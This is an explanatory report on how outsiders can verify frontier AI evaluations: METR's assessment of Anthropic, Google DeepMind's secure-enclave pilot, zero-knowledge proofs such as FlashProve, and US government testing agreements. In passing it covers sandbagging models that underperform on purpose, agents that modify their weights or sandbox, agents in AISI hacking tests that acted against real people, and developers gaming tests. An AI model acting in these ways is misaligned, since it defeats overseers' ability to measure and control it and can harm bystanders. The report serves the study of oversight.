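The main alternative to relying on METR's word is evidence transparency, Cotra's principle that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity and not for METR, thinks that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies is premature. An auditor needs a precise claim to check and an accepted way of checking it. Research on loss of control of AI has neither, and most of the companies' claims are too vague to prove or refute. Cotra thinks evaluators should produce new evidence, much as scientists do, and let other scientists argue about what it means.

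Cotra argues that outsiders will generally have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying about what it saw, but shouldn't also have to trust its judgement on difficult scientific questions. Readers of the November assessment have to do both, and their trust in METR's judgement matters more because so much of the evidence was ambiguous. METR could be honest and still be wrong about whether AI caused 80 or 40 per cent of the acceleration.

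There is also an argument from incentives. Scientists outside the companies would suffer from a catastrophe as much as anyone, but gain much less from faster progress than the companies' employees do. Cotra expects that these scientists would push for different trade-offs between safety and speed, but they can't while the companies know so much more than they do.

Cotra cites METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in as an example of how close an evaluator can bring readers to its own understanding. METR described its methods but withheld its prompts and code, and Cotra thinks a careful reader can interpret that report about as well as Cotra can. This isn't true of the November assessment, probably because of its subject more than METR's standards. METR could explain what some AI agents had done and why without revealing much about how to build a better model, but explaining why a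 company's models were improving so quickly could reveal more.

This makes research acceleration the hardest case for Cotra's principle, because the same level of detail that would let rivals copy a safety method would here let them copy a way of building better models. If companies shared evidence privately with each other, the public would not see it but rivals still would. Cotra also says that attempts to set up such sharing have proved very difficult.

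The LessWrong essay *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* contrasts transparency with "evidence-laundering", in which an assessor reports only that, based on private facts, things look fine. The term is a little unfair to METR's assessment, which included estimates, ranges and a list of what was missing, and did not say that things looked fine. But it does describe the position of a reader who wants to know why METR believes that AI is the main cause.

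The essay also describes a dilemma for assessors when evidence is missing. If an assessor gives its best guess, a company that is doing surprisingly badly is better off hiding the facts. If it marks companies down for secrecy, they have a reason to open up, but its ratings no longer reflect its beliefs, and a company can dismiss them as uninformed. Grossman's and Milgrom's buyers never face this choice, because in their models the best guess is already that a silent seller's product is of the lowest quality. METR avoided part of the problem because it had seen the evidence and didn't have to guess what Anthropic was hiding. Its terms let it give an honest estimate and separately tell readers how much Anthropic had removed, which puts a little pressure on the company to disclose more without distorting the estimate.

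METR's judgement could be easier to trust if a second team read the same evidence and published its own conclusion. Anthropic already works with several evaluators, but it would have to give them the same material and let them disagree in public. In EconoTimes' report on the six METR employees, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. If two teams with full access put AI's share of the acceleration at 80 and 75 per cent, readers would have much better grounds for believing the estimate. If the second team put it at 30 per cent, readers would learn that the evidence was too ambiguous to support either figure.

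Anthropic could also agree to release the evidence after a delay. Rivals will discover some of its methods independently, and newer methods will replace others, so a description that would help a competitor today may be of little use in a year. At twice the old rate of progress, secrets should lose their value faster. But the evidence would also become much less useful to regulators in that time, because it would describe models that Anthropic had already replaced.

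## Google DeepMind's test in a secure enclave

METR protects what it learns from OpenAI and Anthropic mainly through contracts and careful habits. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, relied more on hardware in a pilot it announced on 27 August 2026. Two outside groups tested one of its Gemini models inside a sealed part of a computer, which was meant to hide the model's weights from the testers and the testers' questions from Google. The pilot showed that the method can work for a small model and a fixed list of questions, but the testers still had to trust Google in several ways, and the scores were not made public.

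### Why both sides have something to hide

When an evaluator tests a model through a developer's API, every question arrives on the developer's servers as readable text. The developer could store it, and it could end up in training data, deliberately or by accident. This is test contamination. A model that has trained on the questions gets a better score without necessarily getting better at anything else. Suppose a model can answer 60 per cent of the questions on a test. If a random fifth of them leak and the model learns those answers by heart, its score becomes

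0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68,

and nobody can tell from the 68 per cent that its abilities haven't changed. On a safety test, a company could get the same effect by training the model to refuse those particular prompts.

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues point out that AI tests are harder to protect than school exams, because people who sit an exam can memorise only a little of it. They cite GPT-4, which solved ten of ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on Google's pilot, cites work by Xu and others that found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of 31 models.

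A developer can promise not to keep the test questions, but the evaluator usually can't check whether it has kept them. The makers of ARC-AGI, a benchmark of puzzles, preferred not to rely on such promises, so they tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions and kept their fully private set off OpenAI's servers.

An evaluator could keep its benchmark private by running the model on its own computers, but the developer would then have to hand over the weights. Trask and colleagues know of no case in which a developer has given an outside evaluator a frontier model's weights to protect a benchmark.

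*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) argues that a good test has to protect the developer's model from the evaluator and the evaluator's test from the developer. The paper calls this mutual privacy. Let P_M be what the developer wants to keep private and R_M what it needs from the evaluator, and let P_E and R_E be the corresponding sets for the evaluator. A mutual privacy problem arises when P_M overlaps with R_E and P_E overlaps with R_M, so that each side needs something the other wants to keep private.

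A developer does not directly need to see the test, but it will see the questions if it monitors evaluators to check that they follow the agreed rules.

Evaluators may also want to hide how they score the answers. Bucknall and colleagues draw a comparison with the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in the company's cars detected official emissions tests from clues such as speed and the position of the steering wheel. An AI developer wouldn't need software to detect the test, because it usually knows when a test is happening and keeps control of the model throughout.

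One solution would be a neutral intermediary who sees both sides' secrets, but developers would have to give up some control, and everyone would have to trust the intermediary. With an enclave, a machine does most of the intermediary's job.

### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is a hardware-isolated part of a computer whose contents the machine's operator can't read. Businesses use enclaves when they rent computers from a cloud provider they don't fully trust. On an ordinary rented machine, the provider could read whatever is in memory, or run a different program than the customer asked for and send back false results.

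The processor encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. It makes a new key each time the enclave starts, keeps it in hardware that no software can read, and destroys the key when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts anything it writes to disk.

Remote attestation protects against someone swapping the program in an enclave for a different one. The hardware provides signed evidence of which program is running. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to derive a private key for signing. The manufacturer publishes certificates so that anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. As the enclave starts, each layer of software, from the firmware up to the application, is hashed before it runs. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the software changes. The chip signs a report containing these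 hashes.

Before sending any data, the user checks that the signature is genuine and that the hashes match the expected software. It also checks that the report contains a random number it just supplied, since an operator could otherwise reuse an old report. Ideally, anyone can rebuild the software from its public source code and get the same hashes. Otherwise, users would know that the enclave was running some fixed program but not which one.

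The report also contains a public key that the enclave has just created. The user sets up an encrypted connection with this key, so only the enclave that produced the report can read the data.

These protections fail if the attested program itself leaks data. A program that lets an administrator log in or copies its input elsewhere will still get a valid signature. Enclave software therefore needs remote login switched off and outgoing messages removed or tightly limited.

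The same technique can protect two users from each other. Trask and colleagues use the example of two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short program that compares two numbers, reports which is larger and deletes everything. Each millionaire checks that the enclave is running that program and then sends in their balance.

An AI test is harder to arrange because the programs contain secrets too. The developer's inference code, which runs the model, could reveal how the model works, and the evaluator's code could reveal what the evaluator is looking for. But any program is made of simple operations that aren't secret, such as adding two lists of numbers. Each side can therefore black out parts of its code, and a tool called syft-restrict checks that the hidden parts use only operations from an agreed list, none of which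 can send data out of the enclave. The evaluator can't read the developer's hidden code but knows that the code can't pass on the questions.

### Earlier pilots

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried this on a small scale in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a test on an Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI. The test used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's own, and five rows of the biology dataset CAMEL-bio as test data. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), moving the files and running the test took 1 minute 11 seconds.

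Neither side risked exposing a secret in this pilot, since GPT-2 and the data were both public. The evaluators could see the model's architecture, though not its weights. A developer with a secret architecture would be unlikely to let evaluators see it.

MLCommons, a consortium that makes AI benchmarks, had worked on a similar problem in medicine. Its MedPerf platform tests medical AI on data that never leave the institution holding them. MLCommons has also used MedPerf to evaluate encrypted medical imaging models in a Google Cloud enclave.

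### The August 2026 pilot

Both sides had secrets in the August pilot. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which Google doesn't release for others to run. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which launched in January 2026 under the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, tested it on AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve set that no model had processed, and covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The Singapore AI Safety Institute then ran a separate test with its own private prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

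AVERI's test ran on a Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor and a single H100, both of which have enclave features. OpenMined's software, PySyft, handled the uploads and approvals. Trask and colleagues set out the procedure in seven steps:

1. The developer gathers its weights and inference code, the evaluator gathers its prompts and evaluation code, and they confirm that they want to work together.
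2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. The only special power this brings is the ability to turn it off.
3. Each side asks the enclave for its signed hashes and checks them.
4. If the two programs have to fit together closely, each side can share a mock version of its model or test, so that the other can write code without seeing the real one.
5. Each side uploads its code and secret files over an encrypted connection. It should do this only if the hashes match.
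6. Each side reads the other's code, apart from any blacked-out parts, and tells the enclave whether it approves.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and sends the result to whichever side they agreed should have it. They then shut the enclave down.

In the general design, only summary scores leave the enclave. In this test, the model's full responses also left, because AVERI's staff graded the answers themselves. The responses were encrypted so that AVERI could read them and Google couldn't. This let AVERI use human judgement on difficult answers, but it also saw more of the model's output.

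| | Google | AVERI | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes | No | No |
| Test prompts | No, by design | Yes | No |
| Model's responses | No, by design | Yes | No |
| Inference code | Yes | Not all of it | No |
| Findings | Confidential report from AVERI | Yes | No |

MINT Research reports that AVERI gave Google its qualitative findings and some small-scale figures in confidence, and that no safety score for Gemini was published. Readers know that the method ran but not whether Gemini behaved safely. This is reasonable for a first trial, but in the disclosure models, a confidential channel informs outsiders only if it ends in a published verdict. The enclave controls who receives a result, not what they may publish, so evaluators would still have to negotiate publication rights, as METR does.

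The computing overhead and running cost are also unclear. Trask and colleagues put the overhead at under 5 per cent, but they take this figure from Nvidia's 2023 account of the H100 and don't report a measurement from the pilot. They don't give a running cost. They say the main obstacle is now the human work of reaching legal agreements and reviewing code, and they hope to standardise the process until it is as easy as looking for the padlock in a web browser.

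AVERI took no payment for the test and refuses cash from frontier developers, but it accepts free API credits from several of them, including Google DeepMind. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that Google also gave early funding to PySyft. These ties can't weaken the encryption, but they matter a little because the public depends on the partners' word that the set-up was sound.

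### Trust in Google and the chip makers

An enclave normally protects a customer unless the cloud provider and the chip maker work together to cheat. In this pilot Google was the cloud provider and also the developer, the party that wasn't supposed to see the questions. Trask and colleagues disclose three shortcomings that required more trust in Google:

- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.
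- Nobody outside could rebuild the enclave's operating system and get identical hashes, because each build uses private signing keys. The source code is open, though, and outsiders have validated the build process.
- Gemini relied on some of Google's proprietary code, which would have taken too much engineering to replace. AVERI couldn't inspect all of it or check it against the list of permitted operations. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted it.

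The first and third of these weaken the usual argument about collusion. A dishonest verification service could vouch for the wrong software without the chip maker's help, and code that nobody has checked could contain a way for data to leak out. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". More accurately, Google couldn't see them without subverting its own security. That is still a big improvement on an ordinary API, where a company could keep the questions because someone forgot to turn off a log. Google seems unlikely to have gone to such trouble over a batch of prompts for its cheapest 2.5 model, but the temptation could be greater with a test that decides whether a company may release its best model.

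Using another company's cloud and an independent verification service would remove much of this problem. Users would still have to trust the chip makers, because the lowest layers of a chip's software are closed and nobody else can rebuild them. Trask and colleagues note that these layers are the same for every customer, which makes it hard to target a single customer. But if a chip's secret keys leaked, its attestations would no longer prove anything.

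Enclaves can also leak through side channels, which are physical or statistical traces of a computation, such as its timing, power use or memory-access pattern. Researchers have extracted secrets from earlier enclave designs this way. The technical report doesn't discuss the risk. A simple leak of this kind could occur if encrypted responses left the enclave one at a time. Refusals are usually shorter than full answers, so the cloud operator could estimate how often the model refused without decrypting anything. Developers can prevent this by padding every response to the same length.

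### What the results themselves reveal

Encryption doesn't hide anything that the two sides have agreed to release. A count of how many prompts out of 1,000 a model passed has 1,001 possible values, which is about 10 bits of information. A rival could learn something from it about how good the model is, but practically nothing about its weights. More leaks if an evaluator can run thousands of small tests that it chooses itself, particularly if each one returns log-probabilities, from which the evaluator could compute the model's width. Full text responses also reveal more than a count does, but because the model is already on sale, AVERI saw little that a paying customer couldn't see.

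The evaluator's secrets can leak in a similar way. If a developer received the total scores from two tests that were identical except for one extra prompt, it could work out how the model did on that prompt, but not what the prompt was. The main safeguard is that both sides must approve the code before it runs, which works only if they keep track of what earlier runs revealed.

The pilot also didn't prove that the model in the enclave was the one that Google's customers use. The check on hidden code shows where data can go, so it would pass even if the developer had uploaded a more cautious version of the model. Bucknall and colleagues think developers could have a motive to do this, since the version that does best in a safety test may not be the one that sells best. They suggest giving every version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about its design. An enclave could attach a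 hash of the weights to its result, but customers would need evidence that the same weights were answering their requests. Developers could provide that evidence by also running the commercial service in attested enclaves, or perhaps with cryptographic proofs. Even then, the commercial product may have filters and standing instructions that the tested model lacked.

### Which evaluations suit an enclave

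Enclaves suit fixed sets of questions, because both sides can agree on the code in advance and the evaluator doesn't need to see anything until the end. They are especially useful when the questions themselves are dangerous. A government might have a list of questions about nuclear weapons that it would never send to a company's API. Enclaves also let benchmark makers reuse the same secret questions on the next model.

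When a benchmark's questions are secret, outsiders can't notice bad ones. Truong and colleagues suggest that benchmark makers keep the questions and answers private but publish what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. An enclave suits this approach because it can keep the questions and answers private while the rest is published.

Developers can also help evaluators test better. After an early audit by METR, then called ARC, Anthropic said it could have helped ARC find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about ARC's method. Bucknall and colleagues accept that keeping methods secret can prevent this kind of help, but think the independence may be worth it. A developer could partly make up for the lost help by telling evaluators more about the model.

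Some evaluations require access to the model's internals, which Tlaie and Farrell consider necessary for finding hidden risks. In principle, an enclave could allow this by running an evaluator's code that examines the model's activations and releases only a conclusion, such as whether they show signs of deception. But researchers who study a model's internals usually look at one result before deciding what to try next, and getting approval for each new piece of code would be slow. The August pilot involved only asking the model questions.

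Secure enclaves are less suitable for testing AI agents, because agents need tools and often a connection to the outside world. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a hacking test in which the UK institute gave agents internet access so they would have the tools a real attacker has. In a small number of runs, the agents acted against real people. An enclave with no outside connection would have prevented this but made the test less realistic. Evaluators could build an imitation internet inside the enclave, but both sides would then have much more code to review. The institute now also monitors its tests as they run, which would be awkward in a system designed to stop data leaving until the end.

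Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could help contain AI agents, because a model that changed its own weights or its sandbox would no longer match the attested hash, and the machine would halt. The attestation they describe measures each layer of software as it loads, so detecting later changes would require further checks during the run.

The size of the best models is another obstacle. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fits on one H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, or at least 13 such chips for the weights alone. Those chips would need encrypted connections between them, which the pilot's partners have yet to demonstrate. Calling Flash-Lite "frontier class" is also generous, since Google had made it generally available in July 2025 as the fastest and cheapest model in its 2.5 family.

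An enclave would help least with an investigation like METR's at Anthropic, which relied on interviews and on internal data that its researchers found hard to interpret. The enclave could calculate a trend from Anthropic's private benchmark scores without showing the scores to anyone. But METR could not have written a program in advance for questions that came up only during the interviews.

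## Zero-knowledge proofs of test results

In Google's enclave pilot, outsiders had to trust the chip makers and some of Google's own software. A zero-knowledge proof uses cryptography to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and it needs no trusted hardware. A developer could use one to show that a particular model gave particular answers to a test while keeping the weights secret, and anyone could check the proof on an ordinary computer. In November 2026 Anthropic released a prototype that does this for a model with 400 billion parameters, though only on short texts.

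### How a proof works

Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) gives a simple example. A program adds two secret numbers, 2 and 3, and publishes the total, 5, with a proof that it ran correctly. Anyone can check the proof, but they can't tell whether the secret numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

For an AI model, the secret numbers are the weights. The developer first publishes a commitment to them, a short fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them. It then runs the model on the test and produces a proof that the committed weights gave the model's answers.

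Suppose a model has one layer and three secret weights, w₁ = 2, w₂ = −3 and b = 1. Each question is a pair of numbers. The model computes s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and answers yes if s is above zero. The developer claims 75 per cent accuracy on four public questions:

| Question (x₁, x₂) | s (secret) | Model's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| (1, 2) | −3 | No | No |
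| (4, 2) | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| (2, 1) | 2 | Yes | No |

Before the test, the developer hashes the three weights together with a long random number and publishes the hash. The developer can't later switch to better weights, because they would give a different hash. The random number stops people from guessing the weights. If each weight were a whole number from −10 to 10, there would be only 9,261 combinations, and without the random number anyone could hash them all and look for a match.

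The developer now has to prove that it knows three weights and a random number that give the published hash, and that a model with those weights gets three of the four questions right. Even someone who saw all four answers couldn't work out the weights, since weights of 1, −1 and 0 would give the same answers.

To build the proof, the developer writes the calculation as a list of equations, such as s₄ = 2w₁ + w₂ + b for the last question, and commits to every number in them. The checker then picks a random number r. Let e₁ to e₄ be the errors in the four equations for s, meaning the left side minus the right. If the developer is honest, they are all zero, and so is

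e₁ + e₂r + e₃r² + e₄r³.

If the developer claimed a perfect score by writing s₄ as −2 instead of 2, e₄ would be −4 and the sum would be −4r³, which is zero only if r is zero. In general, if any of n equations is false, at most n − 1 values of r make the sum zero. If r can take 2¹²⁸ values, a false entry among a million equations has practically no chance of going undetected.

The developer keeps the weights secret by mixing random numbers into the committed values and revealing only a few combinations of them. Real systems replace the checker's choice of r with a hash of everything the developer has committed to, a hash whose value the developer can't control. Anyone can then check the proof without contacting the developer. Cryptographers call a short proof like this a zkSNARK. Steps such as checking whether s is above zero take many more equations than additions do, and large models contain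 many such steps, which is one reason proofs are slow.

A developer can also choose how much detail to prove. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, describe a simple bundle with one proof per question. Readers can see every answer and calculate any measure they like, but a rival could train a copycat model on the answers. The developer can instead prove only the overall accuracy, which takes more computation and reveals less to outsiders. South and colleagues point out that a face recognition system with good overall accuracy may do much better on white and male faces, which an auditor could discover only from the detailed results.

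A developer could reveal even less by proving only that its score is below some limit. On a test of dangerous capabilities, this would reassure a regulator without telling rivals how far below the limit the model was. But the regulator would have to set the limit. If the developer chose it, readers who reasoned like Grossman's apple buyers would assume the score was just below it.

### From small models to FlashProve

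South and colleagues gave the first complete demonstration of zero-knowledge proofs of test results across many kinds of model, but the models were small. One recognised handwritten digits, and its proofs totalled less than 100 megabytes. The largest kind they tried was a small language model built to replicate GPT-2, which needed a separate proof for every token (a word or part of a word) it produced. The proofs hid the models' weights but revealed their general architecture.

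Two other systems from 2024 extended the idea. ZkAudit had developers commit to their training data as well as their weights, so that auditors could check claims about both. zkLLM handled language models with up to about 13 billion parameters. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026), citing zkLLM, estimates that the best zero-knowledge methods were still thousands of times slower than running the model.

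Some later systems were no more practical. A 2025 preprint by Xie and others reports 150 seconds per token for an 8-billion-parameter model on one processor core, according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, an August 2026 comparison of published figures. At that rate, a thousand-token answer would take over 41 hours. *NanoZK* (2026) proves a model's computation one layer at a time, but its complete measurements cover only single blocks much narrower than those in a modern language model, and a checker still has to verify every layer to trust the answer. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) called the burden on the prover "prohibitive" and proposed a lighter kind of proof.

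Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a much faster prototype built with researchers from the universities EPFL and MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. Anthropic and its partners tested it on Meta's open model Llama 4 Maverick. According to *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026), the only earlier proof for Maverick took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve takes about a minute for a single request of that length, or about nine seconds per request when it handles 24 together.

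*Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) attributes the speed to three design choices. Maverick has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token, and FlashProve's work grows with the smaller number. FlashProve proves requests in batches after the model has answered, so it can process all the tokens of a finished text at once. It also loads the weights a piece at a time, so one chip is enough.

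Its closest competitor may be a system from Attestable, a startup that announced $20 million in funding in August 2026. The launch post describes practical zero-knowledge proofs as a problem that people had considered impossible and that the company had solved, while its technical post labels the results "alpha". noze gives the figures for Attestable, and those for FlashProve come from Razzaq and from Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*:

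| | FlashProve | Attestable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters |
| Proving speed on one H100 chip | 110 tokens per second | 53 to 77 tokens per second |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
| Proof size | 18.78 MB per request | 4.6 to 8.3 MB |
| Time to check | 17 seconds | 0.16 to 0.65 seconds |
| Cost compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times the GPU time | Not published |
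| Can outsiders rerun it? | Yes, the code is public | Not as of 12 August |

Attestable's proofs cover longer texts and are quicker to check, but the company hasn't named its proof system, so outsiders can't judge how secure it is. FlashProve's slowdown is approximate, because Anthropic proved a version of Maverick with 4-bit weights and compared it with an 8-bit version running on eight chips.

These speeds are good enough for a short written test. FlashProve could prove the answers to 1,000 questions of 1,024 tokens each in about 2.6 hours on one H100, after spending 39 minutes on the commitment. The proofs would take up almost 19 gigabytes. Checking them one after another would take 4.7 hours, but a single processor thread can check a proof in 21 seconds, so a 24-thread machine checking 24 at a time might finish in 15 minutes.

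The length limit is a bigger problem. Reasoning models often write far more than 1,024 tokens before they answer, and an agent working on one of METR's longer tasks writes vastly more. Agents also use tools, and a proof about the model wouldn't show that a tool had returned genuine results.

FlashProve's code needs checking too. The team used Lean, a language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs, to prove the protocol's security and to build a slow reference verifier. A faster verifier in ordinary code agreed with it on every test proof. But Pogorelec reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match. The prover, which developers run, has no such formal checks. A bug there shouldn't help a dishonest developer, because the verifier would reject a false proof, but it could leak information about an honest developer's weights, the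 trade secret that the system is meant to protect.

Maverick's architecture was already public, so the test also didn't show whether FlashProve can hide a secret one. Anthropic describes the work as "intermediate progress", and no laboratory plans to deploy the system, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026).

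### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof can show that the model's answers match the answer key, but the key might be wrong, or the questions might have little to do with the danger they are meant to measure. A proof also can't cover a person's judgement, which is a problem when people grade free-form answers by hand, as AVERI's staff did with Gemini's responses in the enclave pilot. A developer could use an AI grader instead and prove that it gave certain marks, which would take extra computation, but readers would still have to decide whether to trust the grader.

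Proofs also support high scores much better than low ones. If a committed model solves 40 hacking exercises out of 50, it can solve at least those 40. If it solves two, the cause might be a poor prompt, a missing tool or too few attempts. The developer could include the prompt in the proven statement so that readers can judge it, but readers would still see only the attempts the developer chose to prove. Proofs are therefore weakest on tests of dangerous capabilities, where developers want low scores.

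A model that underperforms on purpose would also pass, since the committed weights did produce the bad answers. In principle, a developer could also prove the results of evaluators' checks for sandbagging, but someone would have to specify each check exactly in advance, and proving one that involved fine-tuning would take far more computation than proving a few answers.

The developer has to read the evaluator's questions to run the model, so this method does not give both sides the privacy that the enclave was meant to provide.

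Finally, like the enclave pilot, a proof of a test result doesn't show that customers get the model that was tested. To show that, a developer would have to prove that its answers to customers came from the same committed weights. Proving this for every request would multiply its computing costs by more than 70.

South and colleagues suggest a cheaper method, in which customers challenge the provider to prove a few answers that it has already given. If the provider uses the wrong model for a share f of requests and customers challenge k of them at random, the chance of catching it at least once is

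1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

With 300 challenges, customers would have a 95 per cent chance of catching a provider that swapped models on 1 per cent of requests. FlashProve could answer all 300 in about 47 minutes on one chip. Proving one request in a thousand would add 7 to 9 per cent to computing costs.

The challenges would have to come from ordinary customers, or from evaluators the provider couldn't recognise. Otherwise the provider could serve the tested model only to evaluators. The provider would also need to run the model with nearly the same rounding as the prover, or an honest answer might fail.

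### What repeated commitments could settle

A developer that publishes a new commitment whenever it changes a model could answer some questions that a single proof can't, such as whether the model trained on the test. If the developer commits to its weights on Monday and the evaluator writes the questions on Tuesday, a proven score can't come from memorising them. Once the developer has seen the questions, the evaluator needs new ones for the next model.

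Customers could also use a record of commitments to check for changes to a model. People sometimes suspect that a company has quietly made its model worse, and the record would show whether the company had at least declared the same weights throughout. However, one FlashProve commitment covers only about 16 million requests, so a busy service might have to issue a new one for the same weights. The two commitments might look different, and the developer would then need to prove that both were made from the same weights.

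Commitments could also expose selective reporting. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 60 per cent, and tests each on a separate set of 100 questions. By luck alone, the best score would be around 69 per cent. If the developer had to commit to every version beforehand and prove a score for each, readers would see the other 19 scores. Rivals would also see how often the developer was training new versions, which it may regard as a secret. The developer could avoid most of this exposure by showing the full record only to an evaluator, but the public would then have to trust the evaluator again.

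These proofs cover only models to which a developer has committed. A company could prove everything about its public model while using a much stronger one internally. Anthropic suggests that regulators could use proofs to check that a company's chips were serving only approved models. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, notes that such a scheme would also need to account for undeclared computation. Regulators would have to know which chips a company had and what each was doing, which they can't learn from a proof about one model's answers.

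Commitments can be useful even without zero-knowledge proofs. When Anthropic redacted METR's assessment in November, for example, it could have published a hash of the complete text. If it released that text a year later, anyone could use the hash to confirm that the text hadn't changed, and rivals would have learned nothing from the hash before then.

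## Confidential model access for the US government

Anthropic refused to give a British parliamentary committee METR's unredacted assessment, but since 2024 it has had an agreement that lets a US government agency test its models. Developers can tell a government things they would keep from the public, because a government doesn't sell a competing model and can punish staff who leak. The United States has relied on voluntary access, and the public knows little about the terms.

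### From testing agreements to an executive order

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute. It made its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI has since renegotiated those agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

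By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers see what a model could do for someone who bypassed its refusals. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

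The announcement gives no scores and doesn't specify who may see the results, how long the government may keep them or whether a company can block publication. The American and British institutes published joint reports in late 2024 on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, so government tests don't have to stay secret. But NIST didn't promise to publish anything under the new agreements.

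On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It created a separate route for models that are very good at hacking. The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop a classified way to measure this ability. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models".

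The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model in development is covered, give the government early access, and help choose "trusted partners" that will use the model early to protect critical infrastructure. By its own terms, this section of the order does not authorise requiring a licence or permit to release a model.

The order allows up to 30 days of early access, counted back from a model's release to trusted partners rather than to the public. If a developer planned to release a model to partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, officials could have it from 1 September, two months before the public launch. An earlier draft called for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

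Thirty days is about 21 working days, slightly more than the 20 that Charnock and colleagues want for even their lowest level of access. But the order sets 30 days as a maximum, with no minimum.

### The unpublished framework

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final but gave no details, as CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Staff met companies the next day to go through it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reports, citing three people familiar with the discussions, that the White House planned to show the framework only to companies in the process. The order doesn't require the White House to publish the text.

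Axios expected the framework to cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and non-disclosure. This list closely follows the wording of the order, so outsiders know the subjects of the rules but not the rules themselves:

| Subject | What the order says | What the public doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Access comes with "appropriate" protection | Which agencies see the results and how long they keep them |
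| Intellectual property | Access comes with requirements on protection and use | Whether agencies may use what they learn for purchasing, regulation or intelligence work |
| Insider risk | Access comes with requirements on insider risk | How agencies vet testers, and whether testers can later work for a rival |
| Non-disclosure | Access comes with limits on disclosure | Whether there are exceptions for Congress, allies or other companies |
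| Covered models | The NSA's director decides, using classified tests | The threshold and which models have crossed it |
| Trusted partners | Developers and the government choose them together | Who they are and whether foreign governments qualify |

Some of these gaps could expose trade secrets. The order requires officials to share the NSA's assessments "with AI developers and researchers as appropriate". The drafters probably meant that each developer should hear about its own model, but the wording doesn't rule out telling a company about a competitor's. Trusted partners pose a similar problem, because some companies that run important computing infrastructure also build AI. If Google or Microsoft qualified as an infrastructure operator, it could get a competitor's model weeks before the public did. The framework may well prevent both kinds of disclosure, but a company outside the process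 can't check.

Smaller AI companies were unhappy about the secrecy, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. In September, 28 organisations used Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to ask the president to publish the framework. The organisations ranged from the progressive Center for American Progress to the free-market Americans for Prosperity. They argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models and help them capture their regulator. They added that Congress needs the text while it works on its own AI rules.

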